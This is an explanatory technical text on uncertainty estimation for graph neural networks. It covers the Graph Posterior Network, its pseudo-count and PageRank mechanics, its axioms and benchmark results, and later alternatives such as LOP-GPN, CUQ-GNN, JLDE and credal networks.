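This update needs many observations of the same case, whereas a classifier usually meets each paper once. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, therefore estimated how many training examples of each class there are near a given input. Their model, PostNet, was designed for independent cases such as images. An encoder network turns the input into a short vector $z$, and the model learns a probability density over these vectors for each class. The pseudo-count for class $c$ is

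$$\beta_c=N_c\,P(z\mid c),$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in the class. Suppose there are 100 training papers on each of two topics. A paper at a point where the densities are 0.40 and 0.02 gets pseudo-counts of 40 and 2. At a point where they are 0.002 and 0.001, the pseudo-counts are 0.2 and 0.1, and the prediction stays close to the prior.

Because a density integrates to one, the pseudo-counts for a class integrate to $N_c$ over the whole space. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. Training raises the density around the training examples and therefore lowers it elsewhere, so the pseudo-counts must shrink far from the data. Earlier models, called prior networks, needed out-of-distribution examples during training to learn the same behaviour, but no set of examples can cover every input a model might receive.

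A normalizing flow estimates each density. It starts from a simple distribution $P_0$, such as a normal distribution, and reshapes it with a series of invertible functions. If $g_c$ maps $z$ back to the simple distribution, then

$$P(z\mid c)=P_0\bigl(g_c(z)\bigr)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial g_c}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for stretching and squeezing, so the density still integrates to one. PostNet and GPN both use radial flows, which expand or contract the space around learned centres.

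The density estimate was essential. Charpentier and colleagues left two classes out of training on a table of sensor readings, then used the total count to tell them from the known classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect, was 89 for PostNet, 51 for an ensemble and 31 for PostNet without the flow.

### The calculation on a graph

GPN begins with each node's features and ignores the edges. An encoder maps the features $x^{(v)}$ of node $v$ to a vector $z^{(v)}=f_\theta(x^{(v)})$, usually with 16 entries. A graph convolutional network, by contrast, mixes in the neighbours' features from its first layer. One flow per class then gives the density at $z^{(v)}$, and GPN converts it to a feature pseudo-count:

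$$\beta_c^{\text{ft},(v)}\propto P\bigl(z^{(v)}\mid c\bigr)$$

Stadler and colleagues set the budget in this step to $(4\pi)^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the length of $z$, rather than to the number of training nodes. For $H=16$ that is about 620 million. The factor has to be this large because densities in 16 dimensions are tiny. The average density at points drawn from a standard normal distribution is exactly $(4\pi)^{-H/2}$, so multiplying by this budget raises the average to 1. With this budget, 31 pseudo-counts do not represent 31 labelled papers, and they are useful mainly for comparing nodes.

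Next, GPN spreads the pseudo-counts over the graph with personalized PageRank weights. Imagine a random walk that starts at node $v$. Before each step it stops with probability $\tau$, and otherwise it moves to a random neighbour. The weight $\Pi_{v,u}$ is the probability that the walk stops at $u$. If $P$ is the matrix of one-step probabilities,

$$\Pi=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\tau(1-\tau)^kP^k.$$

The weights for each starting node sum to one, and nearby nodes tend to get more than distant ones. With $\tau=0.1$, the setting for CoraML, the walk takes nine steps on average. The spread pseudo-counts are

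$$\beta_c^{\text{agg},(v)}=\sum_{u}\Pi_{v,u}\,\beta_c^{\text{ft},(u)}.$$

GPN approximates this sum with ten rounds of message passing, which have no learned weights. In each round, a node replaces its counts with $1-\tau$ times the average of its neighbours' counts plus $\tau$ times its own original counts. This scheme comes from APPNP, an earlier network that spreads class scores in the same way but has no density estimate.

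Finally, GPN adds the prior, which is 1 for each class:

$$\alpha_c^{\text{post},(v)}=1+\beta_c^{\text{agg},(v)}$$

The mean of this Dirichlet distribution gives the class probabilities. Their entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and a low total $\alpha_0$ indicates high epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a node has feature pseudo-counts of (0.2, 0.1) and a neighbour has (40, 2). To keep the arithmetic simple, we give the node itself a weight of 0.3 and the neighbour 0.7, and ignore the rest of the graph.

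| Step | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Node's own contribution | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Neighbour's contribution | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Spread pseudo-counts | 28.06 | 1.43 |
| Posterior after adding the prior | 29.06 | 2.43 |

Class 1 has 29.06 of the 31.49 total counts, so its posterior mean is 92%, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without the neighbour, the posterior would be (1.2, 1.1), with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 0.27. Almost all of the confidence therefore comes from the neighbour. The node's own features have a weight of 0.3 but supply only 0.3% of the propagated pseudo-counts, because they provide so little evidence. If GPN averaged probabilities instead of counts, the node's own weak prediction would lower the mean to 87%.

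### The training loss

GPN trains the encoder and the flows together, with the spreading step included. The loss for a labelled node with true class $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}[\log p_y]-\lambda\,\mathbb{H}[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)].$$

The expected log-probability has the exact form

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_y]=\psi(\alpha_y)-\psi(\alpha_0),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. The entropy is also available exactly:

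$$\mathbb{H}[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)]=\log B(\alpha)-\sum_{c=1}^{C}(\alpha_c-1)\bigl[\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)\bigr]$$

GPN can therefore compute the loss without sampling. In the example, the expected-log term is 0.08 if class 1 is correct and 2.77 if class 2 is. For a node with no evidence, it is 1.00 in either case, so this term penalizes evidence for the wrong class more than no evidence.

The entropy term favours spread-out posteriors, but Stadler and colleagues gave it little weight, setting $\lambda$ to 0.001 on six graphs and 0.00001 on the other two. In the example, it adds only 0.002 to the loss. The size of $\lambda$ affects how closely GPN's output matches a true Bayesian posterior. If a node's pseudo-counts could take any values, the loss would be lowest at $\alpha_y=1+1/\lambda$, with 1 for every other class. With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which one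 label adds one count, but with $\lambda=0.001$ one label adds a thousand. The shared densities and the limited budget keep GPN from reaching such values everywhere, but the loss still favours more evidence than Bayes' rule would justify.

### Axioms and theorems

Stadler and colleagues wrote down three axioms for how uncertainty should behave on a homophilous graph, and proved a theorem about GPN for each.

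Under one axiom, the prediction for a node without neighbours should depend only on the node's own features, and its uncertainty should rise as those features differ more from the training data. The theorem covers the extreme case, in which the node's features are multiplied by a factor $\delta$ that grows without limit. For almost any starting features, the node's pseudo-counts then go to zero, and the prediction returns to the prior. The proof requires an encoder with ReLU activations, which is linear within each of a finite number of regions, and each region's linear map must have independent rows. Once $\delta$ is large enough, the encoded vector keeps moving away from the training data, and the density goes to zero.

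The theorem does not cover data that is only slightly unusual. A paper from an unfamiliar field has ordinary word counts, so the theorem does not guarantee that its pseudo-counts will be low. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that it is unclear how a model should treat such data, since users may want it to be robust or to warn them. The encoder can also discard features that do not help to separate the known classes, and GPN cannot detect unusual values of those features.

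Another axiom requires that if a node becomes more certain on the basis of its own features, its neighbours should become more certain too. The proof is short. Summing the spreading formula over classes gives

$$\sum_c\beta_c^{\text{agg},(v)}=\sum_u\Pi_{v,u}\sum_c\beta_c^{\text{ft},(u)},$$

and the weight on every neighbour is positive. More evidence at a neighbour therefore always means more evidence at $v$, whether or not the neighbour is relevant.

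The remaining axiom requires aleatoric uncertainty to be high when a node's neighbours are ambiguous or contradict one another. Before GPN adds the prior, the class proportions at a node are a weighted average of the proportions at all nodes, with weights that depend on PageRank and evidence. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of this average is at least the weighted average of the entropies, which proves the part about ambiguous neighbours. For contradictory neighbours, Stadler and colleagues show that moving probability at a neighbour from the node's leading class to another class raises the node's entropy, as long as the leading class stays ahead.

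Conflict between neighbours does not reduce a node's total evidence. If a node has two neighbours with pseudo-counts of (40, 2) and (2, 40), each with a weight of 0.5, its posterior is (22, 22). If both neighbours had (40, 2), it would be (41, 3). The total is 44 in both cases. Meneghini and colleagues point out that GPN therefore treats the conflict as noise that more data would not remove, a choice that later work disputes.

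### Detecting classes missing from training

Stadler and colleagues (2021) compared GPN with 13 baselines on eight graphs: four citation networks, two co-author networks and two Amazon product networks. Edge homophily ranged from 0.65 to 0.93. For every graph except ogbn-arxiv, they trained on 5% of the nodes, validated on 15% and averaged 100 runs. They measured accuracy, ECE, the Brier score (a squared error for probabilities) and the detection of unusual nodes. These metrics do not measure the coverage of prediction sets, so they do not show how often a 90% set containing only class 1, based on the 92% in the worked example, would contain the true label.

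The main test removed some classes from the training labels but left their nodes in the graph. On CoraML, a version of the Cora citation network with 2,995 papers, the test removed three of the seven classes, which made up 45% of the nodes. The score is the AUC-ROC, the percentage of cases in which a random node from a removed class gets a higher uncertainty than a random node from a known class. Random guessing scores 50. The ensemble in the table consists of ten graph convolutional networks, and its epistemic score measures how much they disagree. The last column shows the best result of any baseline with either type of uncertainty.

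| Graph | GPN, epistemic | Ensemble, epistemic | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 86.28 | 74.24 | 83.78 (label propagation) |
| CiteSeer | 70.74 | 58.61 | 76.19 (GKDE-GCN) |
| PubMed | 73.91 | 70.99 | 80.32 (label propagation) |
| Amazon Computers | 87.63 | 83.77 | 86.74 (label propagation) |
| Amazon Photos | 91.98 | 88.53 | 94.24 (label propagation) |
| Coauthor CS | 92.09 | 83.19 | 87.33 (energy score) |
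| Coauthor Physics | 94.51 | 92.39 | 92.39 (ensemble) |
| ogbn-arxiv | 74.82 | 70.77 | 80.04 (label propagation) |

GPN beat the ensemble's epistemic score on all eight graphs, but it had the best result overall on only four. The size of its lead also depends on which ensemble score it is compared with. On CoraML, GPN led the ensemble's epistemic score by 12 points but led the ensemble's ordinary confidence, which reached 81.85, by only 4.

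Label propagation is a surprisingly strong competitor, given that it has no neural network and ignores the features. It spreads the known labels along the edges with PageRank weights and counts how much arrives at each node. Papers from a missing class mostly cite one another, so few labels reach them. GKDE-GCN, the best method on CiteSeer, also uses distance to labelled nodes to guide its training. Much of the signal in this test therefore seems to come from the edges. GPN's results on ogbn-arxiv also suggest this, since its score was only 62.17 before it spread the pseudo-counts along the edges.

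Label propagation can't replace a calibrated classifier, though, because its counts are so small next to the prior that it gives every node a nearly uniform prediction. On CoraML, its accuracy was 78.4% and its ECE 64.1%, which corresponds to an average confidence of 14.3%, about the same as a uniform prediction over the dataset's seven classes.

### Detecting noisy features

A second experiment replaced the features of individual nodes with random numbers and left their neighbours unchanged. The noise was either binary, with each entry equally likely to be 0 or 1, or drawn from a standard normal distribution. These are GPN's AUC-ROC scores for telling noisy nodes from clean ones, before and after spreading:

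| Graph | Binary, before | Binary, after | Normal, before | Normal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 89.47 | 55.23 | 100.00 | 56.51 |
| Amazon Photos | 75.24 | 60.52 | 100.00 | 61.89 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 93.05 | 55.82 | 95.54 | 55.85 |

The counts from a node's own features detect the noise well, but the counts spread across the graph barely detect it. Stadler and colleagues consider this correct because information from the neighbours makes up for the noise. On CoraML, GPN correctly classified 81.5% of the nodes with normally distributed noise, compared with 18.4% for a plain graph convolutional network. A user should therefore check the feature counts to find corrupted records and the spread counts to decide whether to trust the final label.

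Both kinds of noise produce features very different from those of real papers. The average CoraML abstract contains about 50 of the 2,879 vocabulary words, and none contains more than 176, whereas binary noise gives a paper about 1,440. The results therefore support the theorem about extreme features more than they show that GPN would detect a subtle error.

Among the real abstracts with the fewest feature counts, one read only "Internal Report 97-01", and several others consisted of authors' names and a report number. After the network spread the counts through the graph, 78 of the 100 most uncertain nodes were outside the graph's largest connected part, so they had fewer neighbours to supply evidence.

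Stadler and colleagues also added normally distributed noise to many nodes at once. With 80% of the CoraML nodes affected, GPN's accuracy fell by less than 5%, while the baselines lost more than 50% when only 20% of the nodes were noisy. GPN's ECE stayed low even when a large share of the nodes were noisy, unlike the baselines'. GPN held up better because noisy nodes have pseudo-counts near zero, so they add almost nothing to the sum in the spreading formula, and the clean nodes determine the prediction. GPN's average evidence also fell as more nodes became noisy, whereas the baselines became more certain as they became less accurate.

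When the edges were rewired at random, aleatoric uncertainty rose for all the models, but GPN's average evidence stayed constant, even though the edges it relies on had become less informative. Stadler and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the average evidence in a node's neighbourhood has not changed. In practice, users can't rely on a low evidence count to reveal bad links.

### Calibration on clean graphs

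When neither features nor edges were disturbed, GPN was usually worse calibrated and less accurate than a plain graph convolutional network (GCN):

| Graph | GCN accuracy | GPN accuracy | GCN ECE | GPN ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 83.1% | 81.2% | 7.96% | 11.68% |
| CiteSeer | 69.0% | 66.1% | 4.33% | 7.42% |
| PubMed | 86.7% | 84.1% | 2.30% | 4.31% |
| Amazon Computers | 81.7% | 82.1% | 9.90% | 9.22% |
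| Amazon Photos | 91.0% | 90.4% | 10.37% | 11.95% |
| Coauthor CS | 92.6% | 86.9% | 7.00% | 18.92% |
| Coauthor Physics | 95.6% | 94.3% | 1.28% | 10.61% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.9% | 69.1% | 2.18% | 6.96% |

The GCN had the lower ECE on seven of the eight graphs without temperature scaling, and scaling would probably have widened its lead. The Graph Posterior Network's flat prior may be part of the reason, because it adds one count for every class. If a node has 30 pseudo-counts, all for one class, the posterior mean for that class is 31/32 (97%) with two classes but 31/45 (69%) with the 15 classes of Coauthor CS.

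Some of the miscalibration comes from choices that improve detection. In a separate test on CoraML's validation nodes, spreading the logarithms of the pseudo-counts reduced ECE from 12.8% to 8.8% and raised accuracy slightly, but the AUC-ROC for detecting missing classes fell from 87 to 71. Changing $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced ECE to 8.3% with almost no loss of detection, but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. These figures come from only a few runs, but they show that GPN's calibration depends heavily on its settings.

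GPN was also not clearly better than other models at identifying misclassified nodes from familiar classes. On CoraML, its confidence separated wrong from right predictions with an AUC-ROC of 81.2, compared with 81.0 for the GCN and 83.6 for APPNP. GPN's total evidence count was less useful for this than its confidence, with an AUC-ROC of 78.1. A later comparison in *probly* (2026), on a small synthetic graph, found GPN's epistemic uncertainty less informative than that of one of its successors.

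GPN takes less compute than an ensemble because it needs only one trained model. On ogbn-arxiv, predicting for the whole graph took 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.06 for a single GCN and 0.55 for the ensemble of ten. Training took about 40 minutes, compared with 5 for one GCN and 55 for the ensemble.

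## Disputes over the Graph Posterior Network and the models that revise it

When two neighbours of a node have confident but conflicting class predictions, the Graph Posterior Network (GPN) gives the node high aleatoric uncertainty and leaves its total evidence unchanged. Stadler and colleagues defended this by arguing that such conflict is irreducible. In *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, Damke and Hüllermeier (2024) replied that more data would resolve the conflict in most graphs used for node classification, so it should count as epistemic uncertainty.

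### Whether more data would settle a conflict

In node classification, collecting more data means adding nodes. A pixel in an image keeps the same few neighbours when more pixels are added, and an atom in a molecule has a limited number of bonds. If two neighbours disagree in these graphs, new nodes won't outweigh either of them, so GPN's treatment is correct. But researchers seldom classify single atoms or pixels in this way, and usually want one answer for the whole molecule.

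A citation network is different, because new papers keep citing old ones. Damke and Hüllermeier use the Barabási–Albert model, a standard model of growing networks in which new nodes prefer to link to well-connected ones. If the $N$-th node starts with $d$ neighbours, then by the time the graph has $M$ nodes its expected number of neighbours is

$$d\,\sqrt{M/N}.$$

Suppose the 1,000th paper in a collection has two neighbours, one on theory and one on databases. When the collection reaches 100,000 papers, we expect that paper to have 20 neighbours. If 80% of the 18 new neighbours share the paper's topic, about 15 of all 20 do, and the difference between the first two hardly matters.

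The argument depends on homophily, since new neighbours can resolve a node's conflict only if they resemble the node. The growth is also an average, and a paper that nobody cites again keeps its conflict permanently. One graph can therefore contain both conflicts that new neighbours can resolve and conflicts that will remain.

### Keeping both opinions

Damke and Hüllermeier's model, LOP-GPN, computes each node's own Dirichlet distribution as GPN does. It then averages the densities of these distributions instead of their counts, using the same PageRank weights:

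$$Q_v(\theta)=\sum_u \Pi_{v,u}\,\mathrm{Dir}\bigl(\theta;\alpha^{(u)}\bigr)$$

Decision analysts call this linear opinion pooling and use it to combine the forecasts of several experts. Damke and Hüllermeier (2024) later pointed out in *CUQ-GNN* that GPN also pools opinions, but by multiplying the densities, each raised to the power of its weight.

The difference is large when opinions conflict, as in the earlier example of two equally weighted neighbours with pseudo-counts of (40, 2) and (2, 40). GPN's posterior of (22, 22) is concentrated around a probability of 0.5. Yet the neighbours' own distributions, (41, 3) and (3, 41) with the prior added, have a density of only about 0.00000001 there, so GPN is most confident in a value that both neighbours rule out. LOP-GPN keeps a mixture with one peak near 0.05 and another near 0.95. Splitting the entropy into its two parts gives:

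| Distribution | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPN: (22, 22) | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.011 |
| LOP-GPN: half (41, 3), half (3, 41) | 0.693 | 0.238 | 0.455 |
| No evidence: (1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

All three predict 50% for each class. GPN's result represents a noisy case backed by plenty of evidence, like a coin tossed many times, while LOP-GPN's represents two confident sources that disagree. The aleatoric uncertainty of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' aleatoric uncertainties, so disagreement between the components cannot raise it.

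In both models the weights are shares of a fixed total, so twenty neighbours that agree provide no more evidence than two. The objection relies on the number of neighbours growing, but neither model benefits from that growth. The dispute is about how to label an existing conflict.

The mixture makes training harder because the loss contains the entropy of $Q_v$, which has no exact formula for a mixture. Damke and Hüllermeier replace it in the loss with a lower bound, the weighted average of the components' entropies. LOP-GPN also needs the PageRank weights themselves, whereas GPN only needs the result of passing counts along the edges. The full table of weights would be too big on large graphs, so LOP-GPN moves small weights back to the node itself.

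### Where the mixture helps and where it is worse

Damke and Hüllermeier compared the models on six homophilous graphs. One test used accuracy-rejection curves, which show how accuracy on the remaining nodes changes as a user discards the most uncertain predictions. LOP-GPN was as accurate as GPN or more accurate at almost every rejection rate.

The exception was the epistemic score from the entropy split. On CiteSeer and two graphs of Amazon products, LOP-GPN's accuracy fell when only the nodes with the lowest scores remained. Damke and Hüllermeier suspect that some nodes with little evidence had received low scores. The table above shows how this can happen. A node with no evidence scores 0.193 and a node with two conflicting neighbours that each have plenty of evidence scores 0.455, so a user who discards the highest-scoring nodes first would keep the one with no evidence. Scores based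 on the spread of the distribution or on its pseudo-counts did not have this problem.

The other main test was detecting classes missing from training, scored by AUC-ROC (50 is random guessing). The last two columns show each model's result with whichever of five uncertainty scores worked best for it.

| Graph | GPN, epistemic | LOP-GPN, epistemic | GPN, best score | LOP-GPN, best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
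| CoraML | 86.2 | 45.2 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| CiteSeer | 76.8 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| PubMed | 73.0 | 66.3 | 73.6 | 69.1 |
| Amazon Photos | 86.5 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 86.5 |
| Amazon Computers | 76.7 | 68.4 | 83.8 | 88.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 66.9 | 54.6 | 68.8 | 68.1 |

GPN's epistemic score was better than LOP-GPN's on all six graphs. On CoraML, LOP-GPN's epistemic score was worse than guessing and its aleatoric score was its best, even though the model is meant to put reducible uncertainty in the epistemic part. Papers from a missing class mostly cite one another, so their neighbours may all lack evidence without conflicting, and the entropy split gives such nodes a modest epistemic score.

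LOP-GPN classified the known classes more accurately than GPN on three graphs, most clearly on Amazon Computers (90.3% against 82.2%) and ogbn-arxiv (63.4% against 55.4%). The lead on ogbn-arxiv means little because the GPN in the rerun was unusually weak. Stadler and colleagues had reported 73.8% for GPN in their own version of the test.

### Letting the network learn how to combine opinions

A user who has to choose between GPN and LOP-GPN must know whether conflicts in the graph are reducible, and Damke and Hüllermeier concede that this is hard to tell in advance. Their second proposal, CUQ-GNN, therefore has no fixed rule for combining neighbours. It reverses the order of GPN's steps:

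1. A small network encodes each node's features.
2. An ordinary graph neural network passes messages between the encoded nodes.
3. A linear map shortens each resulting vector.
4. One normalizing flow per class computes a density at that vector, which becomes a pseudo-count.

The nodes therefore exchange information before the network makes a prediction for any of them. Training determines whether the network moves a node with contradictory neighbours to a low-density region, which gives it little evidence, or to a high-density region between two classes, which gives it plenty of evidence for a mixed prediction.

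The drawback is that GPN's theorems no longer apply, so, for example, greater certainty about a neighbour is not guaranteed to increase certainty about the node itself. Damke and Hüllermeier accept this because they doubt that the axioms behind the theorems hold in practice.

The three versions tested differ in their type of message passing. CUQ-PPR averages with PageRank weights, CUQ-GCN uses graph convolutions and CUQ-GAT uses attention. Once enough uncertain predictions were discarded, all three came close to 100% accuracy on the rest, while GPN stayed well below that. The main exception was CUQ-PPR on the Amazon graphs, where discarding nodes by the entropy-based epistemic score barely improved accuracy.

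CUQ-GNN was weaker at detecting nodes from classes left out of training. With pseudo-counts as the score, the best of its three versions beat GPN on CiteSeer (77.5 against 76.8) and ogbn-arxiv (68.4 against 66.9), but did much worse on PubMed (64.2 against 72.9) and CoraML (78.2 against 87.1). This is probably because message passing trained to separate the known classes also pulls unfamiliar nodes towards them before the flows measure density. No version was best in every case, so users of CUQ-GNN have to choose a network instead of a pooling rule.

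### Two incompatible results for the same model

The published results for GPN under noise contradict each other. In 2021 Stadler and colleagues reported high accuracy on nodes with normally distributed noise. In 2024 Damke and Hüllermeier ran a similar test, building on the original code and settings, and GPN's accuracy collapsed:

| Graph | GPN, 2021 | GPN, 2024 | LOP-GPN, 2024 | Random guessing |
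|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 81.5% | 17.9% | 81.7% | 14.3% |
| Amazon Photos | 88.3% | 12.6% | 91.2% | 12.5% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 65.5% | 4.4% | 57.5% | 2.5% |

The tests evaluate predictions on different nodes. Stadler and colleagues disturbed one node at a time and checked the prediction for that node. Damke and Hüllermeier disturbed a random subset of nodes together and reported accuracy on the undisturbed ones. Evaluating undisturbed nodes should make the test easier, but disturbing many nodes together could make it harder, because an undisturbed node may then have several noisy neighbours.

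That second difference is too small to explain the gap, since GPN lost less than 5% of its accuracy when Stadler and colleagues perturbed 80% of the CoraML nodes at once.

A detail in Damke and Hüllermeier's 2024 results suggests a fault in the calculation. They ran two versions of GPN that weight the edges differently. With normally distributed noise, the two versions have identical accuracies to two decimals on all six graphs, although their accuracies differ slightly in the other tests, for example 80.4% and 80.5% on CoraML with binary noise. Different edge weights should change at least a few labels, unless nearly all nodes received the same label or the edges did not affect the predictions. Accuracy close to random guessing fits either explanation.

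A third experiment supports the 2021 result. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) replaced the features of a subset of nodes with the same kind of noise and measured 81.1% for GPN on CoraML. Their group includes one of GPN's designers, so the confirmation is not fully independent. The *CUQ-GNN* paper also gives 17.86%, but it only repeats the earlier row of results. The 17.86% figure is therefore a poor reason to reject GPN, and LOP-GPN's apparent lead of 64 points under noise is probably not real.

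CUQ-GNN's low accuracy in the same test is easier to believe. CUQ-PPR detected noisy nodes on CoraML with an AUC-ROC of 91.2 but classified only 26.9% of the clean nodes correctly. It mixes the noisy features into the neighbours' vectors before estimating density, so it cannot reduce their influence first.

### What the training loss rewards

A more basic objection to GPN, LOP-GPN and CUQ-GNN is that all three learn a distribution over class probabilities from labels, and labels don't show how uncertain the model should be. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman showed in 2022 that minimizing the usual loss removes all epistemic uncertainty. Damke and Hüllermeier acknowledge that this result is a problem for their own models.

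The loss is the expected negative log-probability of the true label, averaged over the model's distribution $Q$. Because $-\log$ is a convex function,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[-\log\theta_y]\;\ge\;-\log\bar\theta_y,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the mean of $Q$. Replacing any spread-out distribution with a single point at its mean therefore never increases the loss. The lowest loss belongs to a model that treats its class probabilities as exactly known.

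Suppose a model cannot distinguish between ten papers, of which seven are about theory and three are about databases. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters (7, 3) has an average loss of 0.664, one with parameters (70, 30) has 0.616, and a single point at 0.7 and 0.3 has 0.611. The loss is therefore lowest when the model expresses no uncertainty about the probability of 0.7, although ten papers are far too few to establish that exact value.

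The usual remedy is an entropy term with weight $\lambda$, like the one in GPN's loss. If the model could choose any distribution for the ten papers, the best one would be a Dirichlet distribution with

$$\alpha_c=1+\frac{f_c}{\lambda},$$

where $f_c$ is the share of the papers in class $c$. With GPN's usual setting of $\lambda=0.001$, the parameters are 701 and 301 and the standard deviation is 0.014. With $\lambda=1$ they are 1.7 and 1.3, and the standard deviation is 0.25. The number of papers does not appear in the formula. Ten thousand papers with the same proportions would give the same answer, although epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink as data accumulates. The entropy term prevents the collapse to a point, but the spread that results comes from a setting the designer chose.

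In 2023 Bengs and the same co-authors questioned more generally whether any loss of this kind can produce faithful epistemic uncertainty. Damke and Hüllermeier respond by using the uncertainties only to rank nodes, without interpreting their numerical values, and judge them by whether noisy or unfamiliar nodes rank highest. GPN's density estimate can support such a ranking, because density falls with distance from the training data regardless of $\lambda$. But it does not justify treating the middle 90% of a node's Dirichlet distribution as a range that contains the true probability 90% of the time.

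### When neighbours differ

Heterophily is also a problem for GPN, which assumes that linked nodes have similar labels and uncertainty. Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested it on Roman Empire, a graph with 18 classes in which only 5% of edges join nodes of the same class. After they removed some classes from training, GPN correctly classified 48.6% of nodes from the remaining classes, while a graph convolutional network with extra connections between its layers reached 87.6%.

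Smoothing can also spoil uncertainty scores that are useful on their own. An energy-based score comes directly from an ordinary classifier's logits $z_k$:

$$E=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

High energy indicates high uncertainty. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same class probabilities, but their energies are −2.4 and −12.4. Energy keeps information about the size of the logits that the softmax discards. GEBM, which Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann introduced in 2024, adapts this idea to graphs by spreading energies along the edges. On the homophilous CoraML, it raised the AUC-ROC for missing classes from 76.0 with plain energy to 81.4, but on Roman Empire it lowered the score from 72.5 to 53.6, which is close to guessing.

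Fuchsgruber and colleagues looked for an approach without smoothing by tracking how much a node's vector reveals about its label at each layer. Their measure is mutual information, written $I$, which is zero when two quantities are independent. In an ordinary network each layer sees only the output of the previous one, so information about the label can be lost but never gained. Message passing breaks this rule, since each further layer brings in nodes one step further away. If $Z^{(i)}$ is a node's vector after layer $i$ and $Y$ is its label, then

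$$I\bigl(Y;Z^{(i+1)}\bigr)=I\bigl(Y;Z^{(i)}\bigr)-\Delta_-+\Delta_+.$$

The term $\Delta_+$ is the information gained from the newly reached nodes and is never negative. The term $\Delta_-$ is the net loss of information about closer nodes. It can be negative because the neighbours' vectors may still contain information that the node's own vector has lost, and the node can regain it from them.

The possible gain depends on how much the new nodes repeat. Fuchsgruber and colleagues define information homophily $h$ as the label-relevant information that the new nodes $G^{(i+1)}$ share with the closer ones, and prove that

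$$\Delta_+\le I\bigl(Y;G^{(i+1)}\bigr)-h.$$

If a paper's own words and its neighbours both reveal its topic, the bound is zero. In another case, there are four topics, the paper's own words narrow them to two, and only the neighbours show which of the two is right. The words and the neighbours then share no information, so the next layer can gain up to $\log 2$. The vectors from different layers contain different information in this case, and a density estimated from the last layer alone may miss part of it.

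Under this definition, information homophily can be high even when edge homophily, the usual measure, is zero. This can happen in a graph with two classes where every edge joins opposite classes, because a neighbour's class then reveals the node's own class exactly. The theory supports using all layers when neighbours add new information, which neighbours with different labels do not always do. It is hard to check whether they do, because $h$ usually cannot be calculated for real data.

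### Measuring density across all layers

The resulting method, joint latent density estimation (JLDE), joins each node's vectors from all layers of a trained network into one vector and finds the $k$ nearest vectors. The uncertainty score is the sum of the distances to them. JLDE needs no retraining and does not change the predicted probabilities, so the network's calibration stays the same.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues compared the Graph Posterior Network's epistemic score with those of other methods. The random features in the noise column had the same mean and variance as the real ones, which makes them harder to detect than extreme values.

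| Method | Roman Empire, missing classes | Roman Empire, noise | Amazon Ratings, missing classes | CoraML, missing classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 64.0 | 66.4 | 51.5 | 81.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 76.2 | 78.2 | 57.9 | 81.4 |
| Energy | 72.5 | 81.3 | 48.9 | 76.0 |
| GEBM | 53.6 | 66.4 | 49.9 | 81.4 |
| JLDE | 76.9 | 93.8 | 61.2 | 80.8 |

JLDE succeeds most clearly at detecting noise. For missing classes on Roman Empire, it leads the ensemble by less than a point, but it needs only one trained network. The best score in the comparison on Amazon Ratings is 61, which is still too low for a user to rely on. Fuchsgruber and colleagues also estimated density from one layer at a time, and the joint estimate did better than these single-layer estimates on both heterophilous graphs. On CoraML, the last layer alone did just as well as the joint estimate, as the theory predicts.

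Low edge homophily is not enough to show that a smoothing method will fail. Chameleon and Squirrel have edge homophily of only 0.24 and 0.21, but GEBM, which uses smoothing, had a better average rank than JLDE with two of the four networks tested on Chameleon and with one of the four on Squirrel.

### Sets of probability distributions

Tolloso and Bacciu (2025), in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, avoid distributions over probabilities altogether. Their networks give each node a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that all count as plausible. For each class $i$, the last layer computes a midpoint and a half-width, and so an interval of logits from $a_i^L$ to $a_i^U$. A modified softmax turns these into a lower and an upper probability:

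$$q_i^L=\frac{e^{a_i^L}}{e^{a_i^L}+\sum_{k\ne i}e^{a_k^U}},\qquad q_i^U=\frac{e^{a_i^U}}{e^{a_i^U}+\sum_{k\ne i}e^{a_k^L}}$$

The lower probability combines the lowest logit for class $i$ with the highest logits for the other classes, and the upper probability does the reverse. The credal set contains every probability distribution within these limits. With two classes, midpoints of 1 and 0 and half-widths of 0.5, the first class has a probability between 0.50 and 0.88. With half-widths of zero, the set shrinks to the softmax distribution, which gives the first class a probability of 0.73.

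Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. In the example these are 0.693, 0.365 and 0.328. The measure also avoids the fault that hurt LOP-GPN, because it correctly assigns more epistemic uncertainty to a node without evidence than to a node with conflicting evidence. Epistemic uncertainty is 0.69 under complete ignorance, where every probability is possible, and 0.44 for a set that spans two conflicting neighbours, with probabilities from 0.07 to 0.93.

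Unlike a conformal prediction set, a credal set has no coverage guarantee. The method does not ensure that the set contains the true probabilities at any stated rate.

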